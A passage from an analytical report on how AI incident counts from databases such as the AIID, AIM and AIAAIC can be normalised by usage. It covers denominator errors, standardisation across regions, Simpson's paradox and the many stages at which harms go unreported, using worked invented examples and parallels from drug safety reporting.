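volume = population × share of people who use AI × use per user,

and Microsoft estimates only the middle term. Suppose two countries each have 10 million working-age people. In the first, half of them use a chatbot and hold two conversations a week, which makes 10 million conversations. In the second, only a quarter use one but they hold twelve a week, which makes 30 million. If harm arises conversation by conversation, the country with half as many users has three times the exposure.

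Use per person varies a lot. OpenAI measured how much reasoning its models did for different users, as a sign of how demanding their requests were. The typical heavy user used seven times as much reasoning as the typical user, and leading countries used about three times as much per person as lagging ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who have had ChatGPT for longer tend to use it more often, so use per person also changes over time. An analyst who divides incidents by users would then see the rate rise every year, even if each message were as safe as before.

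### A trial with counts by country

Neither of the two main incident databases makes it easy to test whether dividing by usage changes which countries have the most incidents for their size.

The AIID has no field for country, as Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, so researchers have had to assign countries themselves. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) did so for 150 early incidents and placed 89 of them in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. AIM, the OECD's monitor, tags most entries with a country, but Mengesha and colleagues found that it lets users download only 100 results at a time. Someone could still build up totals from many separate searches. The latest entries alone are far too few to compare countries. Of the 17 that the OECD listed for 9 and 10 November 2026, the United States and South Korea had three each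 and Australia had two.

Agarwal and Nene give country totals for a third database, the AIAAIC Repository, which collects "incidents and controversies" involving AI and automation. It held 905 entries on 5 May 2024. The table below divides each country's total by its working-age population and by its number of AI users. Microsoft publishes only the share of working-age people who use AI, so the user numbers are that share multiplied by a round population figure. The shares for the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada are Microsoft's for the second half of 2025. China's share, 15.4%, comes from a slightly older Microsoft report quoted by Campus Technology. India has no figures in the last two columns because its share is missing.

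| Country | AIAAIC entries | People aged 15–64 (millions) | Entries per million people | AI users (millions) | Entries per million AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 220 | 1.9 | 62 | 6.8 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 43 | 1.4 | 17 | 3.5 |
| China | 53 | 970 | 0.05 | 149 | 0.4 |
| India | 21 | 970 | 0.02 | | |
| Canada | 18 | 26 | 0.7 | 9 | 2.0 |

Canada has the fewest entries of the five countries, but it moves ahead of China and India when entries are divided by population. Dividing by AI users instead leaves the order of the remaining four unchanged, so the change in order does not come from the data on AI use. Those data do change the size of the gaps. The American rate is 1.4 times the British rate per person and 1.9 times per AI user, while the gap between the United States and China shrinks from about 35-fold to 19-fold.

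A second way to adjust for usage is to divide by ChatGPT's weekly users, at least for the United States and India. Mengesha and colleagues cite about 850 million users worldwide in December 2025, with 18% of them in the United States, or roughly 153 million. India has passed 100 million, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. The United States therefore has 2.8 entries per million users and India 0.2. The United States stays ahead under every denominator, but its lead over India is 20-fold in the raw counts, about 90-fold per working-age person and 13-fold per ChatGPT user. There is no comparable figure for China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot.

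These rates are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is in each country, because the numerator and the denominator cover different things. The repository has 86 entries on the car industry and 75 on politics, and a crash involving a driver-assistance system has nothing to do with how many people use a chatbot. Some entries also predate ChatGPT, whereas the usage figures are from 2025. Many of the cases come from English-language newspapers, which skews the counts towards the United States and Britain. A fair test would count only generative AI incidents from the same months as the usage data, and would apply a consistent rule for deciding where an incident happened. AIM, for example, filed a data breach at Anthropic, an American company, under South Korea because the affected accounts belonged to Korean firms, while AIAAIC's country field can refer to where an incident originated or to where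 its effects were felt.

Dividing by population or usage can make a distortion worse for small countries. Atherton's search of the local press in Kosovo produced at least 15 records, which is more than nine per million people in a country of about 1.6 million. Even if the other 133 records in the same batch all came from the United States, which has about 340 million people, the US rate would be only 0.4 per million. Kosovo would then appear more than twenty times as prone to AI incidents as the United States because one editor searched its press.

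### How errors in usage figures affect the rate

An error in the denominator passes into the rate upside down. If an analyst's estimate of exposure is *c* times the true value, then

*R*/(*cE*) = (1/*c*) · (*R*/*E*).

An error in the usage count changes the report rate by the same factor in the opposite direction, so counting only half of the use doubles the rate. A small undercount changes the rate by nearly the same percentage as an equally small overcount, but a large undercount changes it much more than an equally large overcount. Missing 20% of use raises the rate by 25%, and missing 80% multiplies it by five.

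Estimates of how many Americans use AI show how large *c* can get. Microsoft's share for late 2025 implies about 62 million users of working age. Mengesha and colleagues estimate 243 million weekly chatbot users in December 2025, about four times as many and more than the country's entire working-age population. They scaled up the number of American ChatGPT users using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, so their total probably double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini. Microsoft's figure leaves out teenagers under 15 and people over 64, and may miss a good deal of phone use. The true number is probably in between. The 424 American entries come to 6.8 per million users using Microsoft's figure, or 1.7 using Mengesha and colleagues' estimate.

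A comparison between two countries or products can survive errors of this size, provided they are similar on both sides. If the estimates for A and B are *c*(A) and *c*(B) times the true values, then

measured ratio of A to B = true ratio × *c*(B)/*c*(A).

If both estimates are four times too low, the errors cancel when the two rates are compared. The American rate in the trial is 1.9 times the British one, so the true British rate would be higher only if Microsoft understated American use by more than 1.9 times as much as British use. That could happen if a much larger share of American AI use were on devices that the Windows data miss, but nothing in the published figures shows this.

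Mengesha and colleagues have a way of carrying this uncertainty through to the result. They give each estimate an uncertainty factor *u*, chosen so that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. A factor of 2 around an estimate of 10 million means a range from 5 to 20 million. They then draw thousands of random values from these ranges and see how the outcome varies. If the errors in harms and exposure are independent, the factor for the rate follows from

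(ln *u*(rate))² = (ln *u*(harms))² + (ln *u*(exposure))².

If the harm count is uncertain by a factor of 2 and exposure by a factor of 1.5, the rate is uncertain by a factor of about 2.2. The larger uncertainty dominates, so better usage data would help little while the harm count is much less certain. The authors judge how large each factor should be from the quality of the evidence. They have the most confidence in a direct measurement from an authoritative source, and less in a combination of partial sources. Where no such sources exist, they ask experts for a range, and they give no estimate if it spans more than a factor of 100.

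They also prefer to compare one period with the next, because an error that stays the same in both periods cancels out. But usage sources don't always agree about growth. The OECD found that the share of Japanese people using chatbots more than doubled during 2025. Microsoft reported that Japan's share rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the number of incidents in Japan had doubled over the same time, the report rate would have fallen slightly using the OECD's figure and risen by about half using Microsoft's.

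## How usage weighting changes the ranking of deployments

Dividing incidents by usage changes the order of two products only if their usage differs by enough. If product A has more recorded incidents than product B, it drops below B when its usage exceeds B's by a larger factor than its incidents do:

*R*(A)/*E*(A) < *R*(B)/*E*(B) exactly when *E*(A)/*E*(B) > *R*(A)/*R*(B).

Multiplying both sides of the left-hand inequality by *E*(A)/*R*(B) gives the right-hand one. If A has 60 incidents and B has 20, A needs more than three times B's usage to drop below B.

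Weighting by usage changes the order of some countries in the AIAAIC Repository but not others. China has 2.9 times as many entries as Canada but about 17 times as many AI users, so it drops below Canada. The United States has 7.2 times as many entries as the United Kingdom but only 3.6 times as many users, so it stays ahead. These ratios also show how wrong the usage figures would have to be to change the order. China would move back above Canada only if the figures overstated the ratio of Chinese to Canadian users more than fivefold.

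The same rule applies when comparing one kind of product across two years. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations of this kind tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 58.6% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose.

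The fall from 60% to 33% follows almost directly from their assumptions, though. They had no count of harmful conversations, so they estimated one by multiplying the number of conversations by a share of bad responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's published results for its own models. They assumed this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Dividing the estimate by the number of conversations just gives an average of those shares. The evidence that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's testing rather than from the usage data.

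*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage and finds that usage is growing substantially faster, so incidents per unit of use are falling. The finding holds under extensive sensitivity tests. But the incident index mixes actual harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked, and the usage index mostly reflects consumer products, although the paper is mainly about businesses and AI agents. The paper describes its conclusion as directional rather than definitive.

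The reversal rule shows when the ranking changes, but not whether the new ranking is correct. To check that, we need a case where we know the true harms, and the simplest one to use is a hypothetical example.

### An invented example with known harms

Two products, X and Y, operate in two regions, North and South. Most of X's users are in the North, and most of Y's are in the South. The unit of exposure is the user-month, one person using the product for one month. In both regions, Y causes one and a half times as many harms per user-month as X. One in ten harms in the North reaches the incident database, but only one in a hundred in the South does, perhaps because the database's contributors don't read the South's local press.

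| | X, North | X, South | Y, North | Y, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use (million user-months) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| True harms per million user-months | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| True harms | 800 | 200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Recorded incidents | 80 | 2 | 30 | 12 |

Products X and Y each have 100 million user-months in total. X causes 1,000 harms and Y causes 1,500. An analyst who sees only the usage and the recorded incidents has to work out which product is riskier.

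### Counting incidents and dividing by use

X has 82 recorded incidents and Y has 42, so the raw count makes X look about twice as harmful. Dividing by use gives 0.82 incidents per million user-months for X and 0.42 for Y. The order can't change because X and Y are used equally. The adjusted comparison is therefore still wrong, even though the analyst has perfect usage data.

The error comes from where people use each product. The database captures 8.2% of X's harms but only 2.8% of Y's, because most of Y's harms happen in the South. X's harms are 2.9 times as likely to appear, which more than offsets Y's 1.5-fold higher harm rate. Report rates rank two products wrongly whenever the safer product's harms are more likely to be reported by a factor larger than the ratio of the higher harm rate to the lower one.

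Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades because they rely on doctors and patients to report side effects. In its 2005 *Guidance for Industry*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "reporting rate" for the number of reports divided by the number of patients exposed. It warns that these rates "can by no means be considered incidence rates", even for comparing one drug with another. The FDA still recommends calculating them, because an unusually high rate may deserve a proper study, but it treats comparisons as a source of hypotheses.

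AI researchers have begun to propose similar rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that converts AIID counts into rates using exposure figures for each type of system. The model also corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from surges of public attention. The search-trend correction could help if interest in AI jumped from one year to the next, but it would not help with X and Y unless the analyst applied it separately to each region.

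Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that comparing deployed AI systems requires a denominator, comparable operating conditions, and data collection that captures each system's failures in comparable ways. X and Y meet these requirements within each region but not overall, which suggests comparing them one region at a time.

### Standardising to a common regional mix

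In the North, X has 80 incidents in 80 million user-months, a rate of 1.0, and Y has 30 in 20 million, a rate of 1.5. In the South the rates are 0.10 and 0.15. Y is ahead in both regions. To get one figure for each product, we can average its two regional rates, as though both products had half their use in each region:

- X: (1.0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55
- Y: (1.5 + 0.15)/2 = 0.825

The ratio of Y to X is 1.5, which is correct. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. It works here because the reporting fraction depends only on the region. If *p*ᵣ is the reporting fraction in region *r*, each product's report rate there is its harm rate times *p*ᵣ, and dividing one by the other removes *p*ᵣ:

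(*h*(Y)ᵣ · *p*ᵣ) / (*h*(X)ᵣ · *p*ᵣ) = *h*(Y)ᵣ / *h*(X)ᵣ.

If Y's harm rate is the same multiple *k* of X's in every region, the standardised rates also have the ratio *k*. With *s*ᵣ as the region's share of the common mix,

Σ *s*ᵣ · *k* · *h*(X)ᵣ · *p*ᵣ / Σ *s*ᵣ · *h*(X)ᵣ · *p*ᵣ = *k*.

The analyst can rank the deployments without knowing *p*ᵣ, but needs it to recover the level of harm. X's standardised rate is 0.55 per million, while its true harm rate is 10.

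*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) proves a related result about illnesses that doctors often miss. The method can estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when it can't estimate how common the condition is in either, because an unknown constant cancels. The proof assumes that every diagnosis is correct and that within a group each true case has the same chance of diagnosis. It also assumes that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to, which makes it possible to compare groups whose cases doctors diagnose at different rates. The method also needs data on undiagnosed patients, and an incident database has no comparable records of ordinary use.

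The assumption about correct diagnoses matters for AI because the AIID accepts allegations without ruling on them. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) gives a formula for how false positives distort a ratio. Suppose 1% of one product's users and 2% of another's suffer a harm, and a real harm is 100 times as likely to produce a record as harmless use is. The measured ratio is then about 1.5 instead of 2. If the harm is ten times rarer among both products' users, the measured ratio is about 1.1. False reports therefore make products look more alike, especially when real harm is rare.

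### Why the standardised order can differ from the overall order

*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an analysis of Danish doctors that the economist H. Westergaard published in 1882. From 1815 to 1870, 341 of the doctors died. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, Westergaard expected 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. He then used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, and expected 392. Doctors now looked healthier than other men living in the same kinds of places, because many of them lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were much higher than in the country as a whole.

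A similar reversal appeared early in the Covid pandemic. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares Chinese figures from February 2020 with Italian ones from 9 March. In every age group, a smaller share of confirmed cases had died in Italy than in China, yet the share for all ages together was higher in Italy. Most Italian cases were people aged 60 and over, while most Chinese cases were people aged 30 to 59. By mid-March, the age-adjusted share had also become higher in Italy, at about the time hospitals in parts of the country were reportedly collapsing.

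For X and Y, region plays the part that age played in Italy and China. A method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, which Keiding and Clayton describe, splits the gap between two overall rates into a part due to the rates themselves and a part due to the mix. Y's overall report rate is 0.40 below X's. Y's higher rates within the regions add 0.275, and its concentration in the South subtracts 0.675:

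0.275 − 0.675 = −0.40.

Keiding and Clayton also show that standardising to the combined population amounts to weighting each event. X accounts for 80 of the 100 million user-months in the North, so each of its incidents there gets a weight of 100/80 = 1.25. In the South it accounts for 20 of the 100 million, so the weight is 5. For Y the weights are 5 in the North and 1.25 in the South. The weighted totals are 110 for X and 165 for Y, again a ratio of 1.5. These weights correct only for how each product's use is spread across regions, although they look like influenza weights. For example, one of X's incidents in the South gets a weight of 5, although it stands for 100 harms.

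This becomes a problem if Y is riskier than X in one region and safer in the other. Suppose Y still causes 15 harms per million user-months in the North but only 2.5 in the South. Y then causes 200 harms in the South, of which 2 are recorded, giving a report rate of 0.025 per million. With half the use in each region, Y's true average is 8.75 harms per million and X's is 10, so X is riskier. But the standardised report rates are 0.76 for Y and 0.55 for X, which makes Y look riskier, because harms in the North are ten times as likely to be recorded and so dominate the average.

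Within each region the comparison is still correct, with Y 1.5 times as risky as X in the North and a quarter as risky in the South. The error comes from combining the regions without knowing how much harm goes unreported in each. If Y has the higher report rate in every region, it is the riskier product under any common mix, provided reporting depends only on region. If Y's report rate is higher in some regions and lower in others, the overall order depends on both the reporting fractions and the mix. Keiding and Clayton quote Kitagawa's warning that no single summary can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates.

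### Putting usage in the place of influenza cases

Meijers and colleagues weight each influenza sequence by the number of confirmed cases per sequence in its region. The equivalent for AI would be the number of true harms per recorded incident. An analyst without a count of harms might substitute usage and give each incident in region *r* the weight *E*ᵣ/*R*ᵣ, where *E*ᵣ is the region's total use of both products and *R*ᵣ is its total incidents for both.

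The North has 100 million user-months and 110 incidents, so its weight is 0.91. The South has 100 million user-months and 14 incidents, so its weight is 7.14. The weighted totals are

- X: 80 × 0.91 + 2 × 7.14 = 87
- Y: 30 × 0.91 + 12 × 7.14 = 113.

Y correctly comes out ahead, but the ratio is 1.3 instead of 1.5. The totals are also hard to interpret because they are in millions of user-months. We get the figure of 87 by giving X a share of each region's use equal to its share of that region's incidents.

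These weights can never show that one region is more dangerous than another. Adding up all the weighted incidents in a region gives

(*E*ᵣ/*R*ᵣ) · *R*ᵣ = *E*ᵣ,

and dividing by the region's use gives *E*ᵣ/*E*ᵣ = 1. Every region gets a rate of exactly one, whatever happens there. If AI became ten times as harmful in the South, the number of incidents would rise tenfold, the weight would fall to a tenth, and the result would be the same as before. The same algebra does no damage in the influenza method, where the weighted sequences in a region add up to its confirmed cases, which are real information about how much influenza there was.

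Usage weights also cannot show which product does more harm in total. The next table compares the original example with a second one, in which the South reports incidents just as well as the North does but AI there is only a tenth as harmful. Both examples have the same recorded incidents and usage.

| | Harms in the South rarely reach the database | AI is safer in the South |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting fraction, North and South | 10% and 1% | 10% and 10% |
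| X's harms per million user-months, North and South | 10 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Y's harms per million user-months, North and South | 15 and 15 | 15 and 1.5 |
| X's recorded incidents | 80 + 2 | 80 + 2 |
| Y's recorded incidents | 30 + 12 | 30 + 12 |
| True harms, X and Y | 1,000 and 1,500 | 820 and 420 |
| Usage-weighted totals, X and Y | 87 and 113 | 87 and 113 |

In the right-hand column, X causes almost twice as much harm as Y, but Y still ranks first by usage-weighted total. The usage-weighted ranking was correct in the original example because the two regions happened to have similar amounts of harm as well as equal amounts of use.

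Incident counts and usage are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases from those numbers alone. We can still use the common regional mix for the narrower question of which product is riskier within a region. Y is 1.5 times as risky as X within each region in both cases, so someone choosing between them in the North or the South should prefer X. A regulator who wants to know which product has injured more people needs to know how much harm occurred in each region.

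### Weighting by independent harm counts

An independent harm count, such as a survey of users or a hospital register, would supply that. Suppose it finds 1,100 harms in the North and 1,400 in the South, without identifying the product. The weight is now the number of harms divided by the number of recorded incidents, which is 1,100/110 = 10 in the North and 1,400/14 = 100 in the South. The weighted totals are

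- X: 80 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 1,000
- Y: 30 × 10 + 12 × 100 = 1,500.

These are the true numbers of harms. In the second example, where AI is safer in the South, the independent count would find 140 harms there, both weights would be 10, and the totals would again be correct, at 820 and 420. Weighting by an independent count of harms is the real counterpart of the influenza correction. The count sets the total harm in each region, which is then divided between the products according to their incidents.

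Harm counts also make it possible to compare the regions. In the original example, AI causes 14 harms per million user-months in the South and 11 in the North. The South is more dangerous because more people there use Y. But recorded incidents per million user-months are 0.14 in the South and 1.10 in the North, which makes the North look almost eight times as dangerous. Standardising doesn't correct this, because the reporting fraction cancels between products in the same region but not between regions.

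### The cost in noise

When each incident in the South stands for 100 harms, one more or one fewer changes a product's total by 100. X has only two incidents there, and it could easily have had none or five. *Identifying geographic areas with high disease rates* gives the variance of a weighted rate as the sum of the squared weights multiplied by the counts. This formula treats incidents as independent events. Applied to the gap of 500 harms between Y and X, it gives

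10² × (80 + 30) + 100² × (2 + 12) = 11,000 + 140,000 = 151,000.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 390. The 14 incidents in the South account for about 93% of the variance. With a gap of 500 and a standard error of 390, chance alone would put X ahead about one time in ten, even though the analyst knows the weights exactly.

If the analyst instead knows the regional harm totals exactly and calculates the weights from them, the standard error falls to about 280, because a chance surplus of reports in a region lowers that region's weight, which partly offsets the surplus. But real surveys have errors too, and incidents are often not independent. For example, the AIID's cluster of Kosovo records came from one editor's search, and a single search like that in the South could double the count there.

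The raw comparison is much less noisy. X leads by 40 incidents with a standard error of 11, so an ordinary significance test would strongly support the wrong order. Improving reporting in the South would help more than any change in the method. If 10% of harms there reached the database instead of 1%, the standard error of the weighted gap would fall from 390 to about 160.

Standardised rates are noisy too, so health statisticians set minimum event counts for publishing them. In *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018) simulated rates with known true values and checked how often the confidence intervals contained them. They advise against giving a standardised rate based on fewer than 10 events. Other agencies, including the CDC, set the limit at 25. The simplest confidence intervals, based on the normal distribution, were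 unsuitable below 100 events. Morris and colleagues prefer Dobson's method, which gives a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.69 for X's standardised rate and 0.57 to 1.14 for Y's.

Even a minimum of 10 excludes a lot of data. In 2013 to 2015, only 141 of England's 326 local authority districts had 10 or more suicides among women. The AIID added 466 records in a year for all AI products worldwide, so probably few individual deployments would reach 10 incidents.

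An analyst can reduce the noise by relying more on the region with better data. Keiding and Clayton describe a choice that the statisticians Mantel and Haenszel set out in 1959, between weighting groups by their importance and weighting them by the precision of their data. The estimated ratio of Y's risk to X's is 1.5 in both regions, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.0 to 2.3 in the North and from about 0.3 to 6.7 in the South. Weighting by precision would make the answer depend almost entirely on the North. That is sensible if the true ratio is the same in both regions, but if Y were safer than X in the South, it would hide the difference.

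### When one product's harms reach the database less often

So far the reporting fraction has depended only on the region. Now suppose Y's harms are also a third as likely as X's in the same region to reach the database, perhaps because X's maker is famous and journalists follow it closely. Y still causes 1,500 harms, but it now has 10 recorded incidents in the North and 4 in the South.

| Calculation | X and Y, same reporting within each region | X and Y, Y's harms a third as likely to be in the database |
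|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 82 and 42 | 82 and 14 |
| Incidents per million user-months | 0.82 and 0.42 | 0.82 and 0.14 |
| Common regional mix | 0.55 and 0.825 | 0.55 and 0.275 |
| Usage weights | 87 and 113 | 122 and 78 |
| Independent harm counts | 1,000 and 1,500 | 1,444 and 1,056 |
| True harms | 1,000 and 1,500 | 1,000 and 1,500 |

All five calculations now wrongly rank X as riskier. With the common regional mix, the ratio of Y to X drops from 1.5 to 0.5, because the factor of one third applies only to Y and no longer cancels.

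Weighting by the independent harm counts fails here even though the counts are still accurate. X caused 800 of the 1,100 harms in the North (73%), but it now has 80 of the 90 recorded incidents there, so the weights assign it 978 harms (89%). In the South, X caused 200 of the 1,400 harms, and the weights assign it 467. A survey that recorded which product was involved in each harm would avoid this error, but it would also give the ranking without the incident database. With regional totals alone, the estimates for X and Y still add up to the correct 2,500 harms, so checking the totals would not reveal that 444 of Y's harms have been assigned to X.

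## Why reports are not a fixed share of harms

All five calculations in the last example failed because Y's harms were a third as likely as X's to reach the database. That factor was invented, but real differences in the reporting fraction are probably often larger, because a harm has to get through several stages before it becomes a database entry. Mengesha and colleagues list six:

1. Someone detects the harm.
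2. Someone recognises that an AI system played a part in it.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If *q*₁ is the share of harms that pass the first stage, *q*₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then

*p* = *q*₁ · *q*₂ · *q*₃ · *q*₄ · *q*₅ · *q*₆.

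Moderate differences at each stage therefore multiply into a large difference in the share of harms that reach the database. If 80% of harms pass each of the six stages, 26% end up in the database, but if 50% pass each stage, 1.6% do, about a seventeenth as many.

Mengesha and colleagues give examples of harms with very different chances of being recorded. A fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates is very likely to become an entry, as is a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes is very unlikely to become one. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

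### Place

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AIID and their 4,743 reports, almost all of which came from English-language media. AIM has a similar limitation because, according to the OECD, its news feed processes articles in English.

The reporting fraction can change a great deal when someone searches for incidents. Six of the Kosovo records from Atherton's search describe events from August to December 2025, months before the editors added them. The events didn't change in the meantime, and they entered the database because of the search.

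Atherton and McGregor say that coverage depends on press freedom, access to legal records and whether institutions disclose their failures, as well as on language. They expect wealthy countries to be over-represented. The same happens within countries, as with residents' reports of street problems in New York and Chicago. For AI, the size of the differences between countries is hard to estimate. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in six countries, but it relied mainly on articles in English and left out outlets that require a subscription, so it has some of the same gaps as the databases.

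### Product and company

Large companies dominate the records. Richards and colleagues found that at least one of 16 prominent technology companies had developed or deployed the AI system involved in 35% of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and matched 1,901 incidents to companies that file with the US securities regulator. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of those incidents.

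These figures are weak evidence that fame raises the reporting fraction, because the same companies run some of the most widely used AI systems. The AIID's recent records on chatbots and personal harm are weak evidence for the same reason. Of the 11 that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, nine name ChatGPT or GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. ChatGPT had around 60% of web traffic to the main chatbots at the end of 2025, so nine is more than we would expect from its share of use, but with so few records the excess could be chance.

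The evidence is better at the opposite extreme, where nobody knows whose product was involved. In 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, both the developer and the deployer were unknown, and about four-fifths of these involved deepfakes. A pupil who finds a fake nude image of herself in a group chat usually can't tell which program made it. The incident may well reach the database, but without the product's name. In a comparison of image generators, the reporting fraction for such harms is effectively zero, so the makers look safer than they are.

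Individual editors' interests also affect which incidents are reported. Seven of the incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects who was submitting, since many of the reports came from a small team of editors. The number of reports per incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific submitter described stopping the search for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

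Companies could fill some of these gaps by reporting their own failures, but they seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents (1.7%) in their securities filings. The AIID has tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers, but when Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports labeled as such, about 97% were something else, such as a victim's reaction or a quote that a journalist had obtained.

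### Type of harm

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 child-related incidents from the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC. It concluded that slow harms, such as subtle persuasion or a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted because, unlike most sudden deaths, they have no date, place or official investigation. Every incident reached the record through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none contained a child's own account.

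Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that there were 4 million harmful chatbot conversations involving self-harm in the United States in 2025. They found six individual cases in the AIID, or one for every 670,000 conversations. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would contain only one case for every 6,700. Most of these conversations presumably did not lead to an injury, and the reporting fraction for deaths must be far higher, so an analyst who counts deaths instead of conversations needs a different *p*.

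Harms that leave a public record are also more likely to be reported. Eleven of the AIID's 148 records for May to July 2026 concern AI errors in court papers or rulings, mostly invented citations. Court documents are public, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check them. An invented reference in a company's internal memo may do as much damage, but hardly anyone outside the company will hear of it.

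Corporate disclosure is skewed in a similar way. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings mentioned the type of risk behind each incident, either beforehand or in the next filing. The filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. All these incidents were already in a database, so this gap is in addition to whatever the databases missed. The researchers attribute it to companies disclosing what could cost them money, since harm spread over the public rarely gives any one person a claim.

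### Time

The reporting fraction for a given year keeps rising after the year ends. Of the 148 records the AIID added between May and July 2026, 53 have an incident date before 2026. The latest year is therefore less complete than earlier ones, which makes recent growth look too small. Rising media interest has the opposite effect, and Atherton attributes part of the growth in incidents to closer press scrutiny of AI. We can't tell from the counts alone which effect is larger.

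Disclosure habits can change within a couple of years. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, for incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that harmed groups of people or society, companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk in 15% of cases before 2024 and 97% since then. Disclosure of many kinds of AI risk rose together after the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers suspect a common cause rather than any single rule. If press coverage changed as abruptly, yearly incident counts would jump even if the amount of harm stayed constant.

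### What drug safety research has measured

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of side effects since the 1960s, and researchers have often compared these reports with fuller records. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the share reported ranged from 18% down to 2%, a ninefold range that is enough to reverse most comparisons between two drugs.

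Severity explains some of the variation. In general practice studies that covered both all side effects and the more serious ones, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. Serious side effects were therefore about four times as likely to be reported as side effects overall. In hospitals, though, around 95% of serious side effects still went unreported, so severity does not raise the reporting fraction everywhere.

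A drug's newness may also affect what share of its harms is reported. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports about several anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of their second year on the market and then declined, even though doctors kept prescribing them. Many researchers came to expect this "Weber effect" for any new drug. But when Hoffman and colleagues (2014) examined 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010, most did not follow the pattern. Because even the best-known pattern of this kind has proved unreliable, it would be unwise to apply a standard correction for newness to AI products.

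Publicity can have a much larger effect. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine*, describe what happened in New Zealand after the manufacturer of a common thyroid medicine changed the tablets' inactive ingredients but not the active one. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in the previous 30 years to about 1,400 in the next 18 months, roughly a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate. Reporting was heaviest in the areas with the most intense media coverage. Some patients may well have reacted to the new tablets, but it is hard to believe that the medicine had become 2,000 times as harmful. Publicity probably also led people to blame the tablets for symptoms that had other causes, which would have added false reports as well as raising the share of real side effects that were reported.

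### When the count follows the search

In AI, too, a count has risen because a company looked harder. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the hotline to which American technology companies report child sexual abuse material. It received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data it had collected to train AI models.

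Much of the increase from 67,000 to over a million came from one company's checks on existing material, so it does not mean that AI systems produced fifteen times as much abuse material. Dividing Amazon's reports by its number of AI users would make it look like the most dangerous AI developer by a wide margin, while a competitor that scanned nothing would have a rate of zero. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but does not require them to search for it. The reporting fraction can therefore vary from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on how hard each company looks.

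### Legal duties to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents also set different thresholds. The table summarises the main ones, following Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents |
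| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
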